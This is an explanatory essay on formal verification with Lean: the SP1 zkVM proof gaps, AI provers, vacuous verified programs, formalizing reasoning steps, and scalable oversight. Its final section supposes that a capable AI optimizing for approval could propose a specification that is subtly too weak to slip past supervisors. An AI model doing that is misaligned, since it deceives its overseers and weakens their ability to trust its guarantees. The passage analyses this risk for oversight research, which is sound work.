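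The kernel checks only the fifth link. If the extraction tool dropped a constraint or the Sail translation changed an instruction, the kernel could still accept a proof about a different circuit or a different processor. Succinct listed both tools among its assumptions. It also assumed that the mechanism connecting the chips works, and it had not proved that a program reads back from memory what it stored there. Each theorem therefore covers a single instruction, and extending the theorems to a whole program depends on parts that nobody had verified.

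### The jump instruction

The bug was in JALR, an instruction that makes a program jump to another address. The processor adds two numbers to get the address, and the standard requires it to round an odd sum down to an even number. SP1 left out the rounding and required the sum to be a multiple of 4. If the sum were 1,001, for example, the program should continue at address 1,000, but SP1 would reject 1,001 and fail to produce evidence for a valid program.

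In *On Formal Verification and a Bug in SP1 Hypercube*, Gunton (2026) explains for the Ethereum Foundation why the proofs didn't reveal the bug. The theorem for JALR has an extra hypothesis that the sum before rounding is a multiple of 4. Any input that triggers the bug breaks this hypothesis, so the theorem was true but didn't apply to those inputs. The developers had noted in a comment beside the hypothesis that it could be proved from the constraints in a newer version of SP1.

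Proving the hypothesis wouldn't have exposed the bug either. The constraints already force the sum to be a multiple of 4, and rounding leaves such a sum unchanged, so every JALR row that SP1 accepts is correct. The bug affects only rows that SP1 wrongly rejects, and a soundness theorem doesn't cover those. The October announcement used the word "correctness", but Gunton points out that the engineers had set out to prove only soundness.

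Ordinary testing found the bug. The RISC-V organization publishes tests that compare a processor's behaviour with the official model, and SP1 version 6.0.2 passed 62 of the 64 that applied. One of the failed tests covered JALR, and the other covered an instruction SP1 has never supported. Succinct added the rounding in version 6.1.0. Gunton thinks the practical effect may have been small, because compilers almost never produce jumps with odd sums.

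### What the other theorems covered

After the JALR finding, Gunton's colleague Alex Hicks had an AI agent audit the remaining theorems. The agent listed each theorem with its assumptions and judged whether they were reasonable given the RISC-V standard. It found mistakes that the kernel cannot detect.

One theorem, for a comparison instruction called SLTI, had contradictory hypotheses because of a copying error. The same number in the row had to be both 0 and 1, so the theorem applied to no row and its proof was trivial. With the error fixed, the intended theorem was easy to prove, so SP1 had been handling the instruction correctly. Four other theorems used the wrong specification, comparing instructions that load two or four bytes from memory with the official instruction for loading one byte.

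| Type of instruction | Announced | Properly proved | What was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic and logic | 41 | 40 | SLTI had contradictory hypotheses |
| Jumps, branches and related instructions | 10 | 7 | JALR's theorem excluded valid inputs, and two instructions had no theorem |
| Memory | 11 | 4 | Six proofs were unfinished, four of them also with the wrong specification, and one instruction had no theorem |
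| Total | 62 | 51 | |

Apart from JALR, Gunton reports no error in how SP1 handles these 11 instructions, but they lacked the proof that the announcement had promised. Running `#print axioms` would have revealed the six unfinished memory proofs, because they depend on `sorry`. It wouldn't have revealed the contradictory hypotheses, the excluded inputs or the three missing theorems.

Version 6.1.0 also fixed a soundness flaw in a part of SP1 that the Lean work didn't cover, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-40323* (2026). Endor Labs notes that someone reported it through a bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding faults.

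### Why a system is harder to specify than a theorem

When an engineer leaves a requirement out of a specification, the result is usually a true theorem that covers less. A missing condition in a mathematical theorem is easier to catch because it often makes the statement false or trivial, as several of the Erdős problems show, and a prover may expose the mistake. The 40 good arithmetic theorems give no sign that completeness is missing. To notice, a reader has to know what a zkVM should do and check whether the theorems cover all of it.

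A system's specification also depends on its surroundings. The theorems about memory assume seven facts about how the processor is set up, for instance that it runs in its most privileged mode. The project also declares four axioms beyond Lean's standard three. One is that a memory-protection feature of SP1 is switched off, so the theorems don't apply when it's on. Two others concern a check in the official model that should always succeed for SP1. The engineers assumed the result because Lean couldn't finish the calculation within its limits. Gunton considers these two axioms justified, but a user still has to decide whether all four hold for a particular installation.

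The system also keeps changing. Hicks, who leads this work at the Ethereum Foundation, has called the software involved a "large, complex, and unstable stack". The Lean project didn't record which version of SP1 its constraints came from. Gunton recommends recording the versions of everything, repeating the extraction and the proofs whenever the relevant code changes, and stating a few theorems about the whole system instead of many about its parts.

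Succinct has since made much of this possible with a newer set of proofs. As of June 2026, the *SP1 Lean* entry in Reservoir, Lean's package index, listed soundness proofs that use only the standard axioms, and proofs that the constraints in Lean match those in the Rust code. It also listed completeness proofs with five gaps, four of them in the chips for multiplication, division and shifting digits. A completeness proof for JALR would have failed until someone added the rounding, unless the engineers again assumed the problem away. The completeness proofs put the project ahead of most similar work, which according to the security firm zkSecurity has "almost entirely targeted soundness". The entry still describes the project as "not yet an end-to-end proof of the whole zkVM". The Ethereum Foundation hopes to have bug-free systems by 2027.

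### AI provers and Rust code

The SP1 proofs are about constraints extracted from Rust, but other engineers translate the Rust programs themselves. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) applies this approach to eight pieces of cryptographic code, most of them from Plonky3, a toolkit that SP1 also uses. Two tools, Aeneas and Hax, turn the Rust into Lean. Computer arithmetic can fail, for example when a sum is too large for 64 bits, and the translation makes each possible failure explicit. Engineers then write a specification, and people or AI provers write the proofs.

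One of the functions decides how far to shrink a calculation in a single round. It returns the smallest of three limits: a fixed cap, the distance to the final size, and the distance to the size at which the next input arrives. If the current size is 10, the final size 4, the next input's size 7 and the cap 2, the limits are 2, 6 and 3, and the function returns 2. The engineers stated six theorems about it. In February 2026 an AI prover called Aleph proved two of them, that the result never exceeds the cap and that it never exceeds the distance to the final size. The other four still had `sorry` in place of a proof when the paper appeared in May.

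A function that always returned 0 would satisfy both finished theorems. The theorem about the final size also covers only the case in which no further input arrives.

Klaus and colleagues found that AI provers could reliably handle branching code, simple inequalities and routine unfolding of definitions. People still wrote the specifications, chose the mathematical definitions and found the loop invariants, which are facts that stay true each time a program repeats a block of code. For the most ambitious target, the team proved that a calculation with 13 arithmetic steps never overflows and gives the result required by an independent library of cryptographic definitions. The tools couldn't translate the production version, so the engineers rewrote its core in a simpler form. They consider the two versions equivalent, but the Lean theorem covers only the simpler one.

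Two theorems are a tiny sample, and provers have improved since February. *Scaling Lean Theorem Proving for Real-World Code Verification* (Ganguly, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2026) describes EasyProver, an Amazon system that runs many copies of Anthropic's Fable 5. It proved or disproved 597 of 600 statements (99.5%) in a test set drawn from industrial verification, where general models had managed at most 1.67% a few months earlier.

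The researchers therefore made a harder test. An AI agent solved programming puzzles in Rust, Aeneas translated 2,045 of the solutions into Lean, and another agent wrote statements about what each program should do. EasyProver had 30 minutes for each of 2,000 statements and proved 1,054 of them (52.7%). It did much better on edge cases (84.1%) than on explicit contracts (31.0%), which set out what a function requires and guarantees. The score probably understates its ability, because a model wrote the statements and some of those EasyProver neither proved nor disproved may be false. The results still show that loops and fixed-size numbers make ordinary programs hard to reason about, even when the puzzle is easy.

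### Programs that come with their own proofs

AI systems can also write the program and the proof together. Many do so in Dafny, a language in which programmers write conditions alongside the code and an automatic checker tries to prove them. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) report in *AxDafny* that 725 of the 782 programs their system produced for a standard test set passed the checker. They also found that passing the checker and passing ordinary tests measure different things.

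Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) show in *Verified but Vacuous* how large the difference can be. They repeated another team's method with Claude Opus 4.7 on a set of short programming exercises, and Dafny accepted 99.1% of the results. But 94.7% of the accepted programs included no condition on what the answer should be. For these, the checker had established properties such as that the program eventually stops, but generally not that it gives the right answer. Only 1.9% had a condition tied to a separately written specification. This measure tests only form, and a condition can be meaningful without such a tie. The method they copied also never asked for one. Still, it would be a serious mistake to read "99.1% verified" as "99.1% proved correct".

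Their own system rejects any program without this tie, yet 11.5% of its verified Rust programs in one test set and 14.8% in another still failed hidden tests. This can happen when a condition is too weak. If the task is to find the largest number in a list but the specification requires only that the answer is at least 0, a program that always returns 0 will pass. Its proof is valid, even though it returns 0 instead of 7 for the list 5, 3, 7.

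People make such mistakes too. CLEVER is a set of 161 tasks in which a system writes a specification and a program in Lean and proves both correct against an expert's specification. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran AI agents on the tasks and found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 expert specifications. The CLEVER team reviewed the findings and accepted all of them. Where the premises were sound, the best agents succeeded on up to 96.2% of tasks. The best systems in the original evaluation had completed one task out of 161. The scoring differs, but the agents completed up to 59 tasks by the original standard. Proofs have therefore become much easier to obtain, while the specifications they depend on remain error-prone.

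### How much "formally verified" is worth

A proof covers every input that meets the theorem's hypotheses, which testing can't do. In early 2026 ten AI agents wrote lean-zip, a version of the widely used zlib compression software, and proved that compressing and then decompressing any data under a gigabyte returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, kirancodes describes using Claude to test lean-zip with more than 105 million malformed or random inputs. The tests found no memory errors in the verified code, although such errors have affected compression software for decades.

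The attack found two bugs outside the verified code. One was in the part that reads archive files, which nobody had verified. The other was in Lean's runtime, which compiled Lean programs need in order to run. Lean's kernel had checked proofs about the program, but nobody had proved anything about the runtime. The main theorem also doesn't show, by itself, that the program compresses anything. It would hold for a program that returned its input unchanged.

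Companies already rely on this kind of proof where testing is weakest. Amazon uses SampCert, a library verified in Lean, to add random noise to statistics so that nobody can work out facts about individuals. Testing can miss faults in this noise because the wrong kind of randomness looks much like the right kind. Such faults have destroyed privacy guarantees in real systems, according to a talk published by Lean (2026). The proof is over 12,000 lines long. The verified code is also more than twice as fast as a well-known alternative for one type of noise.

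So a buyer has good reason to prefer verified code, but shouldn't assume that a verified product has no bugs. Gunton credits Succinct's announcement for listing its assumptions but says that it still contained significant misleading statements. Gunton also objects to the idea that formal verification can replace testing and review. The JALR bug supports that objection, since a set of standard tests caught it and the proofs could not. Before relying on a verified product, a buyer should find out which version the proofs are about, what they assume and which parts they leave out, and should expect the supplier to test those parts.

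## Ordinary reasoning translated into Lean

Most people who use language models ask about everyday matters, such as what a discount is worth or whether they qualify for a benefit, not about theorems or processor circuits. The model answers with a few sentences of reasoning. A program can check that reasoning too if another program first translates it into a formal language.

### Counting only the answers that have a proof

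Arithmetic word problems are the easiest place to start, because they have exact answers and need few definitions. A common way to raise a model's score on them is to sample many solutions and take the most frequent answer. This fails when the model makes one particular mistake more often than it gets the problem right. Zhou, Staats and colleagues (2024), in *Don’t Trust*, therefore counted only the answers that a program could prove. Their method, Don't Trust: Verify, uses the proof assistant Isabelle and has five steps:

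1. Sampling. Google's Minerva model writes 64 solutions to a problem.
2. Translation. For each solution, a language model takes the final answer, adds "Show that it is" and the answer to the problem, and translates the result into a formal statement. It makes ten attempts.
3. Filtering. A program tries to prove a falsehood from each statement's assumptions. If it succeeds, the assumptions contradict each other and it discards the statement. A model also discards statements that don't seem to match the problem.
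4. Proof. The model turns the prose solution into an outline of a formal proof, and an automatic prover tries to fill in the details.
5. Vote. The most frequent answer among the proved ones wins. If there are none, all 64 answers count.

One of the problems concerns a herd of camels, which have two humps each, and dromedaries, which have one. There are 180 heads and 304 humps. If c is the number of camels and d the number of dromedaries, the formal statement for the right answer is

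given c + d = 180 and 2c + d = 304, show that d = 56

Mixing up the two animals gives the answer 124. It's impossible to prove d = 124 from these assumptions, so that answer doesn't count. The ordinary vote got this problem wrong, and the new method got it right.

The table gives results on GSM8K, a standard set of school word problems. The same medium-sized Minerva model did the translating in every row.

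| Size of the model that wrote the solutions | Ordinary vote | Vote among proved answers |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 27.7% | 48.4% |
| 62 billion | 67.2% | 71.4% |
| 540 billion | 75.6% | 78.8% |

The gain shrinks as the model improves, because a strong model's most frequent answer is usually right already. Better translation helped more. When GPT-3.5 wrote the formal statements for the 62-billion model's solutions, the score rose from 71.4% to 79.4%.

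Much of the benefit came from checking the answer rather than the reasoning. On number theory problems, the ordinary vote solved 23.7% and the full method solved 31.9%. A version that skipped the model's solution and tried to prove each statement directly solved 29.2%. A proof that doesn't follow the model's solution is just as useful to someone who wants only the answer, but it doesn't show that the model's explanation is correct.

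Yao, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *FANS*, applied a similar method in Lean and combined it with a reward model, a model trained to score answers. They trained their own translator on 162,181 pairs of prose and formal statements. With eight solutions per problem from DeepSeek-Math, accuracy rose from 62.6% to 63.8% on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, and from 30.0% to 32.5% on AMC-23, a harder set of 40. The abstract reports the second gain as 8.33%, which is relative to the starting score and amounts to one extra problem. A wrong answer can have a valid proof if the problem is mistranslated, so when Yao and colleagues used voting instead of a reward model, they ignored any proved answer with too few votes.

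### Checking one step at a time

To check the explanation as well, a system has to translate its steps. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, had GPT-4o write a Lean theorem for each step of a solution that seemed to need checking. In one example, a shirt costs $14.40 after a 60% discount, and a model concludes that the original price was $36. With shorter names, the theorem is:

```lean
theorem shirt (sale original : ℝ)
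    (h₀ : sale = 14.40) (h₁ : sale = 0.4 * original) :
    original = 36 := by sorry
```

An automatic prover then has up to 16 attempts to replace the `sorry`. Each step ends in one of four states: it needs no check, its translation failed, the prover proved it, or the prover failed to prove it. A very small neural network turns the sequence of states into a score for the whole solution. The system combines this score with one from a reward model that reads the steps in prose, then picks the highest-scoring of five solutions.

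On MATH-500, a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters got 49.1% right with a single solution. Using the best reward model to pick among five solutions raised this to 58.1%, and adding the Lean results raised it to 60.0%. For GPT-4o, adding the Lean results raised the score from 79.8% to 80.4%. For both models, picking solutions by the Lean score alone did worse than using the best reward model. Checking a step in Lean took roughly four to eight times as many model calls as scoring it with a reward model.

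Liu and colleagues recorded what happened to 43,652 steps from solutions to 500 problems.

| Outcome | Steps | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid Lean statement, proved | 25,017 | 57.3% |
| Valid Lean statement, not proved | 5,792 | 13.3% |
| No valid statement | 12,843 | 29.4% |

The last row combines failed translations with steps that GPT-4o classified as needing no check, so translation failed for at most 29.4% of the steps. (The paper reports that 72.2% of the steps became valid statements, but its counts give 70.6%.) A valid statement can still have a different meaning from the step it translates, and GPT-4o-mini, acting as a judge, rated 18.6% of the valid statements as poor matches for their steps.

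Whether a single step is proved is also weak evidence about the final answer. Proved steps came from solutions with the right answer 56.7% of the time, compared with 40.4% for steps the prover couldn't prove. A correct step can go unproved because the translation is wrong or the prover isn't good enough, and a proved step can belong to a bad solution because its theorem takes the previous line as given. Suppose the model misreads the discount as 40%, writes that the sale price is 0.6 times the original, and concludes that the original price was $24. Lean would accept that conclusion because it follows from the misread discount.

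*Efficient PRM Training Data Synthesis via Formal Verification* (2025) describes a program that checks each reasoning step on the assumption that all the others are correct, so it can label the steps that are wrong. Developers can then train a reward model on those labels.

A translator can also hide a faulty step by repairing it, as GPT-6 Astra did with the polynomial, or hide a gap by filling it. In one test, Gui and colleagues deleted the justification for one step of a proof but kept its conclusion. A faithful translation would have kept the gap, but on one set of competition problems the seven models supplied the missing reasoning in 57% to 86% of the outputs that could be classified. When a model fills the gap, checking the Lean proof can't show whether the original argument was complete.

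Work from 2026 has concentrated on translation. *FaithformBench* (2026) is a benchmark for how faithfully models translate chains of reasoning. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) tests formal statements numerically and checks them for contradictory assumptions. It reports that these tests caught mistakes every model judge had missed. The numerical test works only for statements a computer can evaluate. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) has a model check a prose proof one assertion at a time.

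### LeanTutor: translating students' proofs

Translation should be easier in a small subject, because the translator can be given a list of everything it might need. *LeanTutor* (Patel, Bhattacharyya and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a prototype tutor for proofs about the natural numbers, such as that a + b = b + a. The system translates each step of a student's proof into one Lean instruction and runs it. If Lean reports an error, the system treats the step as wrong, and a model writes a hint.

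The translator, GPT-4o-mini, received descriptions of all the theorems and tactics in the collection, along with five sample translations. In some runs it also received an instructor's solution in both prose and Lean. The researchers wrote the "student" proofs themselves and made flawed ones by deleting a step near the end.

| Method | Steps translated correctly | Correct proofs translated correctly throughout | Flawed proofs handled correctly |
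|---|---|---|---|
| One step at a time, no instructor's solution | 32.9% | 6.7% | 14.4% |
| One step at a time, with instructor's solution | 56.8% | 18.0% | 30.1% |
| Whole proof at once, with instructor's solution | 51.8% | 26.7% | 21.9% |

So restricting the subject did not make translation reliable. The correct proofs averaged six steps. A translator whose errors were independent would need to get about 98% of steps right to translate 90% of six-step proofs without error. The instructor's solution helped, but the translator relied on it too much. In 51% of the steps it got wrong, it had copied an instruction from that solution. A student whose proof differs from the instructor's is therefore more likely to get bad feedback.

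These figures probably understate what is possible now. GPT-4o-mini was a small, cheap model even in 2024, and all the experiments cost less than $4 in total. The scoring was also strict, since a translation counted as correct only if it matched the reference instruction or left the proof in the same state. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that the tutor may attribute its own translation error to the student, though their spot checks suggested this was not a big problem.

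When the system translated a flawed proof correctly, Lean made its hints more accurate. Across 21 such proofs, two graduate students rated the accuracy of the hints at 3.7 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.1 for hints from the same model without Lean. Both versions scored 3.4 on identifying the student's error.

### A benefits rule in Lean

Outside mathematics, a translator also has to deal with words that have no exact definition. Suppose a made-up rule says that people qualify for a benefit if they earn less than $200 a week and have made a reasonable effort to find work. Maria earns $180 a week and applied for 12 jobs last month. A model concludes that she qualifies. In Lean, the argument could look like this:

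```lean
theorem maria_qualifies (Person : Type) (income : Person → Nat)
    (ReasonableEffort Qualifies : Person → Prop)
    (rule : ∀ p, income p < 200 → ReasonableEffort p → Qualifies p)
    (maria : Person)
    (h1 : income maria = 180)
    (h2 : ReasonableEffort maria) :
    Qualifies maria :=
  rule maria (by omega) h2
```

The first two lines introduce people, their incomes and two properties that a person may have. The premises are `rule`, which states the two conditions for qualifying, and the facts `h1` and `h2`. `rule` is a function, by the correspondence between proofs and functions. It takes a person, a proof that their income is below 200 and a proof that they made a reasonable effort, and returns a proof that they qualify. The last line supplies all three arguments. The tactic `omega`, which does whole-number arithmetic, proves that Maria's income is below 200 from the fact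 that it is 180.

Lean checks whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If Maria earned $210, `omega` would fail. If the model had left out the second condition, the proof would fail because `h2` would be missing. Neither failure would show that Maria doesn't qualify, because the rule makes meeting both conditions sufficient, not necessary. An agency that writes "if" usually means "only if" as well, but someone has to add that to the formal rule before Lean can support a refusal.

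Lean can't check whether the premises are true, so someone has to look at Maria's payslip. If it covered only part of the week and she really earns $230, `h1` is false, but the theorem is still valid.

The premise `h2` has a different problem. `ReasonableEffort` is only a name here, and the proof would work just as well with any other name. *Reasoning without Gold Standards* (2026) has models compare everyday sentences with formal versions, one condition at a time, and instructs them to treat such names as labels, so `InBlueJacket x` counts as a translation of "in a blue jacket". By that standard, `ReasonableEffort` is a faithful translation of "reasonable effort". It preserves the logic of the rule but gives no way to decide whether Maria's 12 applications were enough.

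The translator could replace `h2` with a test and a fact that Lean can use:

```lean
    (effort : ∀ p, 10 ≤ applications p → ReasonableEffort p)
    (h2 : applications maria = 12)
```

Lean can now derive that Maria made a reasonable effort, because 12 is at least 10. But the number 10 isn't in the original rule. Someone who sent the same careless letter to ten employers would pass the new test, and someone who spent the month preparing for two promising interviews might fail it. Choosing a number makes the decision checkable, as a precise criterion in a rubric does, but people can still disagree about whether the number is right.

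The translation is still useful because it separates the judgements from the logic. An official can see that the model's decision rests only on one rule and two facts. A careful reader could see this in the prose when there are only two conditions, but real benefit rules can have dozens, with exceptions to exceptions, and a reader can easily overlook one. The agency also has to check the formal rule only once before using it for every applicant, although a mistake in that rule would affect all of them.

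### Overseeing systems more capable than their supervisors

As AI systems improve, they will produce more arguments that are too long or too difficult for their supervisors to follow. Researchers call the problem of supervising such systems scalable oversight. Miranda (2026), in *Asking the Right Question*, a short post on a personal page at Stanford's computer science department, proposes using Lean for it:

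1. A person decides what to ask and checks that a formal statement expresses it.
2. An AI system, which nobody has to trust, searches for a proof.
3. Lean's kernel accepts or rejects the proof.
4. If the kernel accepts it, the person relies on the statement without reading the proof.

This works however capable the system is. Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which has a very long proof but a very short statement. The Riemann Hypothesis also has a short formal statement, and experts had checked that statement before anyone announced a proof.

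Miranda wrote the post after colleagues complained that models produce text faster than anyone can read it, so people skim it and become confident about things they don't understand. Miranda accepts that formal proof doesn't remove this danger, and considers a valid proof of the wrong statement worse than no proof. People still have to understand the statement, its definitions and its assumptions, but these are much less to read than the whole argument.

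*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 paper by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposes proofs about what an AI system does in the world, not only about its mathematical claims. This requires three components. A world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

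#### Harmlessness and bounded properties

The main objection is that nobody knows how to formally state the properties people care about most. "This system will not harm anyone" has no agreed formal version, because people disagree about whether it is harmful to give someone upsetting news or to help them do something legal but risky. Miranda sees no reason in principle why feelings, values and relationships, even love, can't be formalized. But the benefits rule shows that agreeing on a definition is harder than writing one. Two officials may each define "reasonable effort" in a line of Lean, and if their definitions differ, checking them in Lean won't show which is right.

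Even with an agreed definition of harm, the proof would depend on the world model. Consider a program that recommends doses of a painkiller. To prove that its advice never damages a patient's liver, engineers would need equations for how every patient's body handles the drug. If the equations leave out an illness that slows the body's breakdown of the drug, the proof is still valid, but patients with that illness may be harmed. Engineers can test the equations against medical data, but no proof can establish that they describe every patient correctly. A system that talks to millions of people on any subject would need a far larger model, which would also have to cover how people respond to what they read.

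Supporters can reply that a narrower proof is still worth having. Engineers could prove that the dosing program never recommends a total of more than 4 grams in 24 hours, counting the doses already entered. The limit involves only addition and a comparison, and the proof would cover every possible input. It wouldn't account for tablets that the patient forgot to enter, or show that 4 grams is safe for everyone. But it would rule out one dangerous error, and doctors could concentrate on the questions that need medical judgement.

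This reply is convincing as long as nobody presents the narrow property as the broad one. "Proved never to exceed 4 grams" can easily become "proved safe" in an advertisement, just as a soundness proof for SP1 became a claim of correctness. Letting the AI system write the specification is also risky. A capable system optimizing for approval could propose a statement that sounds right but is slightly too weak, and its supervisors would have to notice the gap. The proposal is therefore strongest when people can write the statement themselves in a few lines, using definitions that others have already tested.

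Miranda notes that Amazon has used Lean to verify Cedar, a language for writing rules about who may do what in a computer system. Engineers could use similar methods to prove that an access-control program never lets an AI agent open a file outside its own folder, whatever the agent requests. They wouldn't need to define harm or understand how the agent works. The agent could still misuse the files it is allowed to open, so someone would have to decide which files to allow.
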